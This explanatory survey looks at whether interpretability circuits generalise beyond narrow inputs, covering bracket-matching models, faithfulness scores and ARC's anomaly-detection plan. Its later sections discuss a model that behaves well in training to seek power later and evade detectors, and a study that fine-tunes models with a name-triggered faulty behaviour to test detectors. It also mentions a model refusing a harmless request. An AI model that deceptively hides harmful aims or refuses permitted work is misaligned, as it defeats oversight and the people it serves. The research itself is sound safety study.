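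### When the score prefers the worse circuit

All these comparisons rely on faithfulness scores, which can rank two circuits in the wrong order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size that the same discovery method had produced for the same task. They scored each circuit by the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's, and measured how often it gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts. For a task about completing a year, they instead measured whether the answer was valid. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better score does worse on the other prompts. The table covers four tasks in pretrained language models, including naming the indirect object, and gives the average loss in percentage points when the score picked the wrong circuit.

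| Discovery method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

Under ordinary resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but the resulting losses were small. Most of the circuits were good, so many pairs were close. Zero ablation led to more mistakes, and sometimes much more serious ones. When the researchers made circuits by swapping connections in and out of known ones instead of using a discovery method, zero ablation misranked 53% of pairs on the year task, with an average loss of 26 points.

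Some of these reversals are a matter of definition. Suppose the model gives "Mary", the right answer, a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. One circuit gives them 0.48 and 0.52, so it gets the answer wrong, but its KL divergence from the model is only 0.003. Another gives them 0.90 and 0.10, which gets the answer right with a divergence of 0.47. Geng and colleagues would call the first circuit worse, but it's arguably the better description of the model. They acknowledge that the two measures can disagree. They also found similar rates of reversal when they scored circuits by the logits or probabilities of the right answer.

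The main proposed explanation is that ablation replaces the signals a circuit's components receive from outside the circuit. A circuit can therefore score well because it works well with the replacement signals, even if it matches the model less closely.

To test this, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored the model's own signals on some of the connections outside the two circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the better score, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so some successes may be partly due to luck, although the check on new prompts makes this less likely. Restored signals can also carry information that the circuit would never have computed, as Geng and colleagues point out, so the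 method helps diagnose the problem but does not provide a better score.

Resampling was also affected, since 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling could be corrected in this way. An activation from a real prompt can still be the wrong one for the prompt being tested. The choice of dataset therefore affects the score in two ways, because it determines both the test prompts and the replacement activations.

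The results give reason for caution about differences of a few points, but they do not undermine the largest transfer failures. A fall from 0.93 to 0.27 is hard to explain by a problem that usually separates circuits that are nearly equal. The results also concern only agreement with the model's answers, and Geng and colleagues note that a circuit can match those answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

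### Many circuits for one behaviour

Calling one circuit "the circuit" for a task claims too much if several explain the behaviour equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues discuss work by Méloux and others, who listed every valid explanation of some very small networks trained on logical functions. They found many circuits that made no errors and several interpretations of a single circuit, and the number of explanations grew rapidly with network size. Rai and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chen and others, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which found that circuits with little overlap can support the same task in language models. Franco and others, whom both groups cite, traced circuits for individual prompts in the name task and found that they fall into families that depend on the prompt template. They didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on another family's prompts, so the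 families could reflect real differences in mechanism or more phantom specialisation.

One practical response is to repeat circuit discovery and keep the connections chosen in most repetitions. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

### Certifying that a circuit is stable

*Certified Circuits* turns repetition into a guarantee. The method deletes each example in the dataset with probability $p$, runs any discovery algorithm on what remains, and does this 1,000 times. If the algorithm includes a component in clearly more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, the component goes into the certified circuit. If the algorithm leaves it out that consistently, the method certifies it as outside. Otherwise the method makes no decision and drops the component from the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, none of the certified decisions would change if someone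 added, removed or replaced up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

examples in the dataset. For the name task in GPT-2 small, the researchers used 100 prompts with $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$. The formula gives 9.96, which rounds down to 9 edits.

A larger guarantee requires using less data in each run. With $p = 0.95$, a run has about five prompts on average. The researchers also certified a circuit for the year task against 50 edits, using $p = 0.99$, which leaves about one prompt per run.

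The guarantee covers which components the method chooses, not whether the circuit works on other inputs. Nine edits can include prompts of any kind, but moving to a new template would replace all 100 prompts. A wrong explanation can also be stable if every prompt in the dataset supports it.

On a harder version of the name task with distracting clauses, certified circuits reached 91% accuracy, ordinary ones 85% and the full model 79%. These are the best results over a range of circuit sizes and settings, so someone who had to choose a circuit before seeing the new prompts might get lower accuracy. The score also counts right answers instead of agreement with the model. A circuit with 91% accuracy must disagree with the full model on at least 12% of the prompts, so it can't fully explain the model's behavior.

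The image results have the same problem in a more extreme form. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But each circuit was built for one class of object and tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100% on crocodiles. We can conclude from the 94% that the parts for recognising an object can still favour it on unusual pictures, but not why the full network gets those pictures wrong.

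Certification could also remove a step that the model always performs, if the model has interchangeable routes for it. If a discovery algorithm picks route A in half of the runs and route B in the other half, neither is certified. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, although those common to at least three recovered nearly all of it. The certified circuits for GPT-2 small don't seem to have lost such steps, since they reached 100% accuracy on the original versions of all three language tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections than the ordinary circuits.

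## Bracket matching, where some explanations failed on new inputs and others predicted them

A transfer test scores an existing circuit on new inputs. Researchers can also use an explanation to predict what the model will do on inputs that weren't used to build the explanation. Three groups tried this with bracket matching, which suits this test because the right answer is always known and the sequences are easy to lengthen or nest more deeply. A fourth group tried something similar with a language model on tasks such as naming the indirect object.

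### Three simplified copies of a bracket model

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on balanced sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. These models predict the next token, so they have to close each bracket with one of the right type, whereas Redwood's classifier only had to classify sequences as balanced or unbalanced. Each layer has one attention head and one MLP, and the residual stream has only 32 dimensions.

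The trained models seem to resemble an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand for transformers. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position. The head in the second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is the one to close next. In `([]`, for example, the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so the head should attend to `(`, which the model should close with `)`.

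The researchers tested the models on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their opening brackets. Each test set had 20,000 sequences. Two sequences have the same structure if their opening and closing brackets come in the same order, whatever their types, as in `([])` and `{()}`.

| Test set | What is new | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Only the bracket types | 100% |
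| Unseen structures, up to 32 tokens | The structure | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen structures, over 32 tokens | The structure | Nearly 100% |
| Greater depth | Nesting up to 20 deep | About 75% |

Researchers often try to understand an attention head by looking at a simplified version of its queries and keys. Friedman and colleagues put such simplifications back into the network, which gave them working copies of the model that they could compare with the original. They simplified the second-layer head in three ways:

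- Projection: they collected queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences and found the directions along which these vary most. The copy keeps only the first few directions and discards the rest.
- Clustering: they sorted the same queries and keys into groups. The copy replaces each one with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention: the copy gives all of the head's attention to the position with the highest score. This simplification uses no data.

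They measured how often a copy chose the same bracket as the original. They also compared the two attention patterns $p$ and $q$ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\tfrac{1}{2} D(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. It is zero if the patterns are identical.

### Four dimensions out of 32

The projected copy, with only four dimensions, matched the model's predictions almost exactly on seen structures. On unseen structures, the model was still nearly always right, but the copy often disagreed with it. A copy made by clustering showed the same pattern. Someone who relied on either copy would have expected the model to generalise much worse than it did.

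The copies' mistakes suggest why. On short unseen structures, the copies tended to attend to a position an even number of places away from the right one. A matching pair of brackets always has an even number of brackets inside it, so the head only needs to attend to positions whose depth is odd when the current depth is odd, and even when it is even. The copies preserve whether the depth is odd or even, which is one of the most prominent features of the queries and keys, but they lose some of the finer detail that separates a depth of 3 from a depth of 5.

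A copy with eight dimensions also did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The original's vectors for these depths roughly continued the pattern of the shallower ones, but were closer together. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the model uses extra directions to tell these depths apart, and that a projection fitted to shallower sequences drops those directions.

Only the greater depths are really outside the training distribution, so calling all of this a failure out of distribution is a little misleading. The sequences with seen structures are at most 30 tokens long, much shorter than typical training sequences. Even fourteen pairs of brackets can be arranged in about 2.7 million ways (ignoring the depth limit), and there were only 200,000 training sequences, so a new sequence drawn from the training distribution nearly always has an unseen structure. The researchers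 tested such sequences too, and the results were almost identical to those for long unseen structures. The copies therefore failed on ordinary new samples from the training distribution, and a researcher could have discovered this without changing the distribution.

### A copy that did better than the model

One-hot attention matched the model well on every test set except greater depth, where the copy was slightly more accurate than the original.

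At these depths, the original head sometimes gives the correct position the most attention but also gives a lot to others. For example, if it gives 0.4 of its attention to the correct bracket, a `(`, and 0.3 to each of two `[` brackets, the square brackets get 0.6 in total, so the model may well choose `]`. The one-hot copy gives all its attention to `(` and chooses `)`. On familiar sequences, the original head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, so using the one-hot copy makes almost no difference.

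Each simplification removes something that hardly matters on familiar inputs but matters on new ones. Projection and clustering remove detail that the model needs to generalise, so those copies do worse than the model. One-hot attention removes a weakness, so that copy does better. Researchers therefore can't correct for simplification by assuming that the real model is always more capable than the explanation implies.

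Fitting the copies to more varied data might help, and Friedman and colleagues expect that clustering would work better if the data included greater depths. But they point out that a feature can matter a lot for generalisation while accounting for little of the variation in the activations. Projection keeps only the directions that vary most, so it may drop such a feature.

### The same test on computer code

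The researchers repeated the experiment with larger models, which have four layers of four heads each and predict the next character in Java functions. The models were trained on functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The researchers projected one head at a time and counted how often the model's correct predictions stayed the same.

Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but it did not clearly differ on Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other clues indicate which bracket comes next, so the prediction depends less on any one head.

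The gap was larger when the model had to predict closing brackets or words that had already appeared in the function, and smaller when it had to predict spaces or Java keywords. For repeated words, one head stood out, and its attention pattern looked like that of an induction head. When the researchers kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement fell to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. Averaging over all heads and characters would mostly hide a failure like this.

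On a task that turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into a sequence of commands, the copies matched the model just as well when a known verb appeared in new combinations, but there was a small gap when the sequences were longer than in training.

### A circuit that averages brackets

Gao and colleagues, who trained models at OpenAI with most weights fixed at zero, used a circuit to predict a failure that they then found in the full model. Their models read Python code. The task was to finish a list with `]`, or with `]]` if it is a list inside another list. The circuit works in three steps:

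1. The token `[` has an embedding that sets off a detector in an attention head in layer 2. The detector is active at every opening bracket.
2. That head gives practically equal attention to all tokens, so its output is the average of the detector over the whole context. It writes this average to a single entry of the residual stream, which the researchers interpret as the nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query. The head also has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens for attention. Only a large enough average beats the sink, and the head then makes `]]` more likely. The sink thus acts as a threshold.

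An average is a poor substitute for a count. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. If $b$ of the $n$ tokens are opening brackets, the signal is $b/n$. The numbers in the table, including the threshold of 0.15, are made up, but the circuit does the same arithmetic.

| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]`, correct |
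| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]`, wrong |

The long nested list gives the same signal as the short flat one. With two opening brackets, the circuit fails when $n$ exceeds $2/0.15$, so it fails at 14 or more tokens.

Gao and colleagues found both errors in the full model, with nothing ablated. An unmatched `[` in a code comment could make the model close a flat list with `]]`. They also tested nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists got longer, the model stopped predicting `]]`, and this failure closely tracked the activation of the depth entry. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists.

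This is impressive because a looser explanation, such as "the model counts how deeply the list is nested", gives no reason to expect trouble with long lists. The result for dense models is weaker evidence about their mechanism. It is consistent with averaging, but a small model might lose track of a long list for some other reason. In the sparse model, the link to the activation makes another cause much less likely.

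The result also gives little idea of how often such predictions succeed. It covers only two predictions from one circuit, and the researchers interpreted circuits for three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple.

The circuit was useful even though it was an imperfect description. It falls short of the causal scrubbing standard, and the researchers simplified it by hand. Layer 3 of the model also writes to the depth entry, apparently amplifying what layer 2 has written. They left this out and scaled up layer 2's output to compensate. To test this simplification, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a rescaled copy of layer 2's. The loss on the whole training distribution rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution altogether, so most of what layer 3 added was redundant.

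### Do the parts mean the same thing everywhere?

Correct predictions about lists don't show that the "depth" entry represents depth in all Python code. Gao and colleagues studied a different circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and found that some of its nodes had exactly the same meaning across all the training data, but others didn't. The attention head's query seemed to be constant, and fixing it at a constant value on all training text raised the loss by only 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

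The six main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of its model, whereas the main parts of the quote circuit have 41, of which that circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues were optimistic that one could understand the quote circuit without any data from the task, but thought this would probably be difficult for the bracket circuit. An explanation of the bracket circuit may therefore depend more on the inputs used to find it, even though the explanation made correct predictions about longer lists.

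### Predicting which rule a model has learned

When a model's training data fits two different rules, its accuracy on similar data can't show which one it has learned. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation by training models to classify sequences of round brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid training sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and is properly nested. Every invalid one has unequal numbers and so fails both conditions. A model can therefore classify all of these sequences correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

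The researchers trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of heads, the weight decay (a penalty that discourages large weights), the starting weights and the order of the data. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 sequences such as `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are badly nested. Sixty-six models accepted every sequence, as a pure counting rule would. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90%, close to what the nesting rule would do. Many of the others fell in between.

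Twelve one-layer models instead accepted a sequence if its first bracket was `(`. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar sequences, because it would have misjudged half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar inputs but not on new ones. An explanation could therefore have been entirely correct about how these models handle their training data and still have missed the rule they follow on other inputs.

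The researchers asked whether a model's attention patterns on familiar sequences could reveal which rule it would use on new ones. A sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets is badly nested exactly when its nesting depth, counted from the left, falls below zero somewhere. The researchers looked for attention heads that, at the end of the sequence, gave every position with negative depth more attention than any other position, or gave every one of them less. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar sequences that contained both kinds of position.

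Models with at least one such head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new sequences. The number of layers and the weight decay also affect which rule a model learns, but the heads helped predict the rule even among models that shared both settings. In every combination of settings where models behaved differently from one another, the median model without these heads rejected no more of the badly nested sequences than the bottom quarter of models with them. None of the one-layer models had such a head or learned the nesting rule.

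The heads were less reliable than the prediction, and 23% of them no longer separated the two kinds of position on the new sequences. A description of what a single head does would often have failed, even though the head's presence still helped to predict the model's behaviour.

### When ablation disagrees

If a head is a sign of the nesting rule, one might expect the model to use it for checking the nesting. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removes any attention pattern. The results depended on the type of head:

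- Some heads always favour negative positions. In models with these heads, ablation made the model reject fewer badly nested sequences, as expected.
- Others, called sign-matching heads, favour positions whose depth has the same sign as the depth at the end of the sequence. In models with these, ablation made the model reject more of them.

Sign-matching heads therefore indicated that a model had learned the nesting rule, but they seemed to interfere with the model's use of it. Li and colleagues conclude that an attention pattern can be useful for prediction without being part of the mechanism.

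The disagreement appears only when the researchers classify heads by what they do on the new sequences. When they classified heads by what they do on familiar sequences, which is how they made the predictions, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. Ablating all the heads at once also makes it hard to attribute the effect to any particular head, although ablating one head at a time gave similar but smaller effects.

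In the same experiment, removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.5% on average but had large effects on new ones. The correlation between the two effects across models was just 0.24. The models may have had redundant parts that compensated for the removal only on familiar inputs. Circuit discovery on familiar inputs could easily discard parts that are redundant there, even if the model needs them on other inputs.

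The method is also limited in practice because it gives only odds for a single model, and because the researchers knew in advance which two rules to look for.

### Checking the mechanism on each input

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) checked whether the mechanism was at work in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each new prompt, rather than assuming that the explanation still held. They used the result to predict whether the model's answer was right.

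When a model names the indirect object of a sentence, its mechanism includes a signal for whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers located this signal using familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. To judge the model's answer to a new prompt, they copied the signal from its activations on that prompt into several familiar prompts. If the model had answered the new prompt with the first name, it should now choose the first name in the familiar ones too. The more often this worked, the more likely they judged the answer to the new prompt to be right. They reasoned that a model that solves a task systematically should use the same steps on new prompts, so a missing signal suggests a guess or an accident.

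They compared this with simpler methods, including the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its answer. The score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The tasks in the last three rows are checking whether a price falls within a range, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter.

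| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Mechanism check | Best confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names in the name task | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Misleading extra answer option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Longer passage from the books | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The mechanism check was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings, and its advantage was largest where the inputs had changed most. In one experiment, the prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked for the country of a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the mechanism check and the best confidence score both reached about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while the mechanism check still scored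 0.931.

In some cases, confidence did about as well as the mechanism check or better. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, confidence scored 0.810 and the mechanism check 0.785. Huang and colleagues say this is because they knew little about the mechanism. The questions range from law to algebra, but the explanation covers only how the model selects one of the lettered options. The mechanism check's score for currency symbols also depends on a rule for extracting "yes" or "no" from the model's reply. A simpler version of the check without that rule scored 0.624, no better than confidence.

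By "out of distribution", Huang and colleagues meant prompts that changed details that should be irrelevant to the task but kept the steps needed to solve it the same. Prompts that repeat both names, on which the circuit in GPT-2 small failed, would not qualify because they leave no unrepeated name to find. The check also requires running the model on the new prompt and seeing its answer, so it can be used to detect unreliable answers but not to predict which prompts will cause them.

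They also found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer when copied between prompts but predicted errors poorly. The model probably computes these activations correctly whether or not it makes a mistake later.

### An algorithm, a fitted copy, and the test each had to pass

Gao and colleagues described an algorithm and made correct predictions from it, while the copies based on projection and clustering, which were summaries fitted to 1,000 sequences, failed on new inputs. An algorithm has an advantage here because "average the detections and compare the result with a threshold" defines an answer for a list of any length. A set of directions fitted to depths of up to 10 may lack what the model uses at depth 12.

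But knowing a plausible algorithm isn't enough to predict a model's failures. Friedman and colleagues also had one for their models: compute the depth, then find the latest opening bracket at that depth. A model that followed it exactly would close every bracket correctly at any depth, but theirs closed about 75% correctly at greater depths. Gao and colleagues predicted a failure because they knew how the model carried out its algorithm, including the shortcut it took.

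The hand-written algorithm Friedman and colleagues used for comparison has a similar weakness. Its first layer divides the depth by the position, so depths of 3 and 4 differ by 0.05 after 20 tokens but only 0.005 after 200. If the trained models do the same, they should confuse neighbouring depths more often in long sequences. The researchers simplified only the models' second layer and acknowledge they couldn't make strong predictions beyond the training data without reverse engineering the layers below it.

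The tests also differed greatly in difficulty. Friedman and colleagues compared each copy with the model bracket by bracket, while Gao and colleagues predicted only the direction of two effects. By the second, easier standard, the copy with eight dimensions did reasonably well. Its overall pattern of errors was similar to the model's, and at shallower depths both tended to go wrong by attending to a depth two levels too high or too low. Conversely, a short program that averages brackets and applies a threshold might agree poorly with the sparse model if scored on every closing bracket in ordinary Python files.

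A prediction about direction can still be strong evidence if competing explanations predict something else. Long lists distinguish a model that averages from one that counts, and badly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets distinguish the two rules that Li and colleagues studied. But almost any explanation would fit the prediction that the model will do worse on deeper nesting. Researchers could find out how much of the contrast comes from the explanations and how much from the tests by applying both kinds of test to both kinds of explanation on the same model. They would score each explanation's agreement with the model on varied inputs and check the specific failures it implies.

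## The arguments on whether narrow work is worth doing

In the 2023 exchange, Olah granted that narrow work makes progress possible where the full problem is too hard, and that it builds skills for harder cases. He held this view even though he worried more than most people about the failures of explanations built on narrow inputs. Such explanations have failed often enough that a researcher might reasonably decide not to build them, but Olah didn't go that far.

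Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is an example that supports his view. The head behaved oddly on the templates of Wang and colleagues, which gave McDougall and colleagues a specific question to investigate on ordinary text. Without the narrow study, singling out this head among the model's 144 might have taken much longer.

But practice helps only if it resembles the harder case. Features that never occur in a template can't interfere with an explanation of it, so a researcher can become very good at finding template circuits without dealing with superposition.

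### Narrow questions

One argument for narrow work is that some questions concern only a narrow range of inputs. A developer may want to know why a model refused one harmless request, or why it behaves oddly on one kind of input. A Redwood researcher who discussed narrow work with Olah made this argument, but added that answers to such questions would probably have to refer to the model's behaviour on a broader distribution.

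A narrow question can be worth asking even if answering it takes varied data. For example, someone who studied only mistakes like "keep … in bay" would find the head that makes them more likely, but would miss the reason it does so, which is that the head also helps to predict correct phrases.

### Using an explanation's failure as a warning

An explanation that holds only on known inputs could still be useful if researchers could tell when it stops holding. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposed this as a plan for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

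The main example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. Its users want to know whether a diamond will stay in the vault, but a thief could swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the predicted video would look the same. The plan has three steps:

1. Collect trusted data in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Explain, from the model's weights and these inputs, why the model predicts that the diamond will appear. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change.
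3. When the model predicts on a new input that the diamond will appear, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake, the image stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. But the atoms have changed, so the usual explanation doesn't apply and the system raises an alarm.

More generally, let $f$ be some number computed from the model's output, $D$ the trusted data and $x^*$ a new input. The question is how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$. In an invented example, $f$ averages 2 on the trusted data and equals 12 on the new input. If the usual mechanisms would give 3 on the new input, they account for only 1 of the 10 points of difference, and the other 9 are suspicious. ARC wants to detect unusual processing even on ordinary-looking inputs,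 which an ordinary outlier detector can miss because it looks for unusual inputs.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says the plan requires a formal definition of an explanation, a way to find explanations that are specific enough, and a way to check whether a particular output is due to a given explanation. ARC considered causal scrubbing a possible basis for the definition, though it was developing its own. It called finding the explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk. Explanations must be specific because a vague one, such as "the model predicts what the cameras will show", is just as true during a theft. Incomplete explanations are also a problem, because a new mechanism must then be distinguished from behaviour that was already unexplained on familiar inputs.

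This is a good argument for explanations limited to known inputs, but those inputs have to be varied. If the trusted data came from a single template, nearly every ordinary sentence would count as an anomaly. The proposal therefore suits an explanation built on the whole training distribution, the kind Olah reluctantly accepted, much better than it suits a circuit for sentences about giving.

Even varied data may not be enough. A former ARC researcher imagines a thief who sends nanobots to take the diamond and an AI that shoots them down with its own nanobots. The diamond is safe, but nothing like this happened in the trusted data, so a detector may well raise a false alarm. A detector could also miss a harmful action by a model that behaves well in training only so that it can cause harm later. ARC hopes that the harmful action would come from a different mechanism than the good behavior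 did. The former researcher objects that the model might have been acting to gain long-run power all along, in which case a broad description of its normal reasons would also cover the harmful action.

### Detectors without explanations

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a simpler form of the idea. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names grouped with "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names grouped with "Bob". They trained detectors on the models' activations for easy questions with four of the Alice names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among hard questions with names not used to train the detectors.

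The score is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so guessing gives 0.5. The best detector, which had access to unlabelled test examples, averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. Detectors without those examples did modestly worse. For Llama, average scores on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5. No detector worked well for every model and task.

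The original version of this test used only one name for each behaviour, and detection was easier on nearly every task. This supports what Johnston and colleagues had suspected, that the detectors were partly recognising the name "Alice". The narrow inputs had made the detectors look better at noticing unusual reasoning than they were.

None of these detectors relied on an explanation of how the model answers, so the results are weak evidence about whether ARC's full plan would work. An ARC talk, *Heuristic Arguments*, points out that ordinary outlier detection treats all directions in the activations as equally important, although some affect the output far more than others. ARC hopes to find the features that causally explain why the model does well on the trusted data and look for outliers in those features. The mechanism check by Huang and colleagues is closer to this plan. It tested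 whether a known signal was at work on each new prompt, and it predicted errors well. But it covered only a few tasks with well-understood steps, and nobody has such an explanation for most of what a large model does. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC was by then pursuing a more basic goal, which was to predict properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, at least as accurately as by sampling outputs.

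### A real model or a toy one

The Redwood researcher asked Olah whether he worried that studying a real model on a narrow distribution is no better than training a small model on that distribution and interpreting it. The researcher mostly agreed with that view and favoured training a model for the chosen distribution by default. To the researcher, the name task seemed a poor choice for studying GPT-2 because it matters little to GPT-2's performance. After skimming between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of web text, the researcher thought the task in its exact form was not very central.

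Olah replied that he might prefer the toy model. A real model probably has many circuits that overlap with the one under study. A narrow distribution doesn't reveal them, but they become active on broader text and may make the explanation misleading. A toy model can be studied on everything it was trained to do, so if its features overlap, the interference shows up as loss that the explanation doesn't recover. It is unclear how much the toy model teaches about real ones, but Olah thought this limitation was at least easy to see.

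Adhikari (2025) ran almost exactly this experiment in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. The training data reduced the name task to symbols. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a middle marker, after which the model must give the name that occurred only once. After "John Mary John", for example, the answer is "Mary". With six names, there are only 60 such sequences. The models had no MLP layers and a residual stream of eight dimensions.

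A sum of skip-trigrams can't do this. Suppose each occurrence of a name adds $s$ to that name's logit. The repeated name gets $2s$, the right answer gets $s$, and a name that isn't in the sequence gets 0. The right answer has a higher logit than the absent names only if $s$ is positive, but then the repeated name's logit is higher still.

A one-layer model with a single head also failed, giving each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it got every sequence right. One head attends about equally to the first two names and raises both logits. The other attends to the repeated name and to the name that differs from it, and its output raises the right name and lowers the wrong one. If $c$ and $i$ stand for the directions that favour the correct and incorrect names, the heads add up to roughly

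$$(c + i) + (c - i) = 2c.$$

The match is only approximate, since the second head's output also points partly along $c$ and $c + i$.

### What two heads imply about twenty-six

This result shows that the logic of the task requires far fewer heads than the 26 in GPT-2's circuit. It also fits Olah's point about toy models. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so an explanation that works on them covers every input the model was built for.

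The toy task result does not show that GPT-2 contains the same two-head mechanism, or that the other heads in its circuit are superfluous. GPT-2's task is much harder because it has to work out that a name comes next, out of about 50,000 possible tokens, and find the names wherever they are in the sentence. In the toy task, the answer is always a name and the names are always in the same three positions. Position information matters, because a two-head model trained without it got only about 70% right. GPT-2's heads also do other jobs, such as copy suppression in head 10.7, so some of them may be active in the name task only because they are useful elsewhere.

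Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be overly complex because the models have to do many tasks at once. That's plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, since none of the models had a second task. A natural next step would be to add tasks one at a time and see when the models stop using the two-headed solution.

The same study also gives a reason not to treat any one toy model as a guide to GPT-2. A two-layer model with one head per layer solved the task perfectly too, but its second head depends on the first head's output. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%. In this one respect the two-layer model is more like GPT-2, where the S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers. The two small models learned different mechanisms from the same 60 sequences, and nobody could have known which was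 the better analogy without looking inside GPT-2.

### Giving up on faithful explanations

The case for toy models assumes that the goal is an accurate explanation. Shlegeris came to reject that goal for larger models. In a January 2024 review of causal scrubbing, he still called the method's score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, or ever would, and he argued that measures of faithfulness therefore don't matter much. He regarded the method's negative results as its main contribution, because they had persuaded Redwood to stop working on interpretability, which he wished it had never started.

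He also thought few others used causal scrubbing because it is somewhat annoying to implement and shows how bad explanations are, which gives researchers little incentive to get it working.

Shlegeris proposed that people who work with model internals should judge their methods by performance on downstream tasks. His examples included weak-to-strong generalisation (training a strong model well with labels from a weaker supervisor) and detecting measurement tampering (where interference makes readings look good). Christiano had also wanted interpretability researchers to have tasks like these so they could tell whether they were making progress.

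One commenter noted that researchers had used causal scrubbing on small models with decent success, including to confirm solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. The commenter asked whether it was also infeasible to find a sparse circuit that has no labels for what its parts do but performs well on some downstream task. A colleague of Shlegeris answered that the pessimism was about explanations a person can fully understand, and had no strong opinion about unlabelled circuits. Much of the work on transfer between variants of a task concerns unlabelled circuits, so it could succeed even if Shlegeris is right.

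### How much of a model an explanation has to cover

Shlegeris had discussed this a month earlier with Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. In their dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), Greenblatt suggested that an explanation of a large model would need to recover about 99% of the model's performance on ordinary text.

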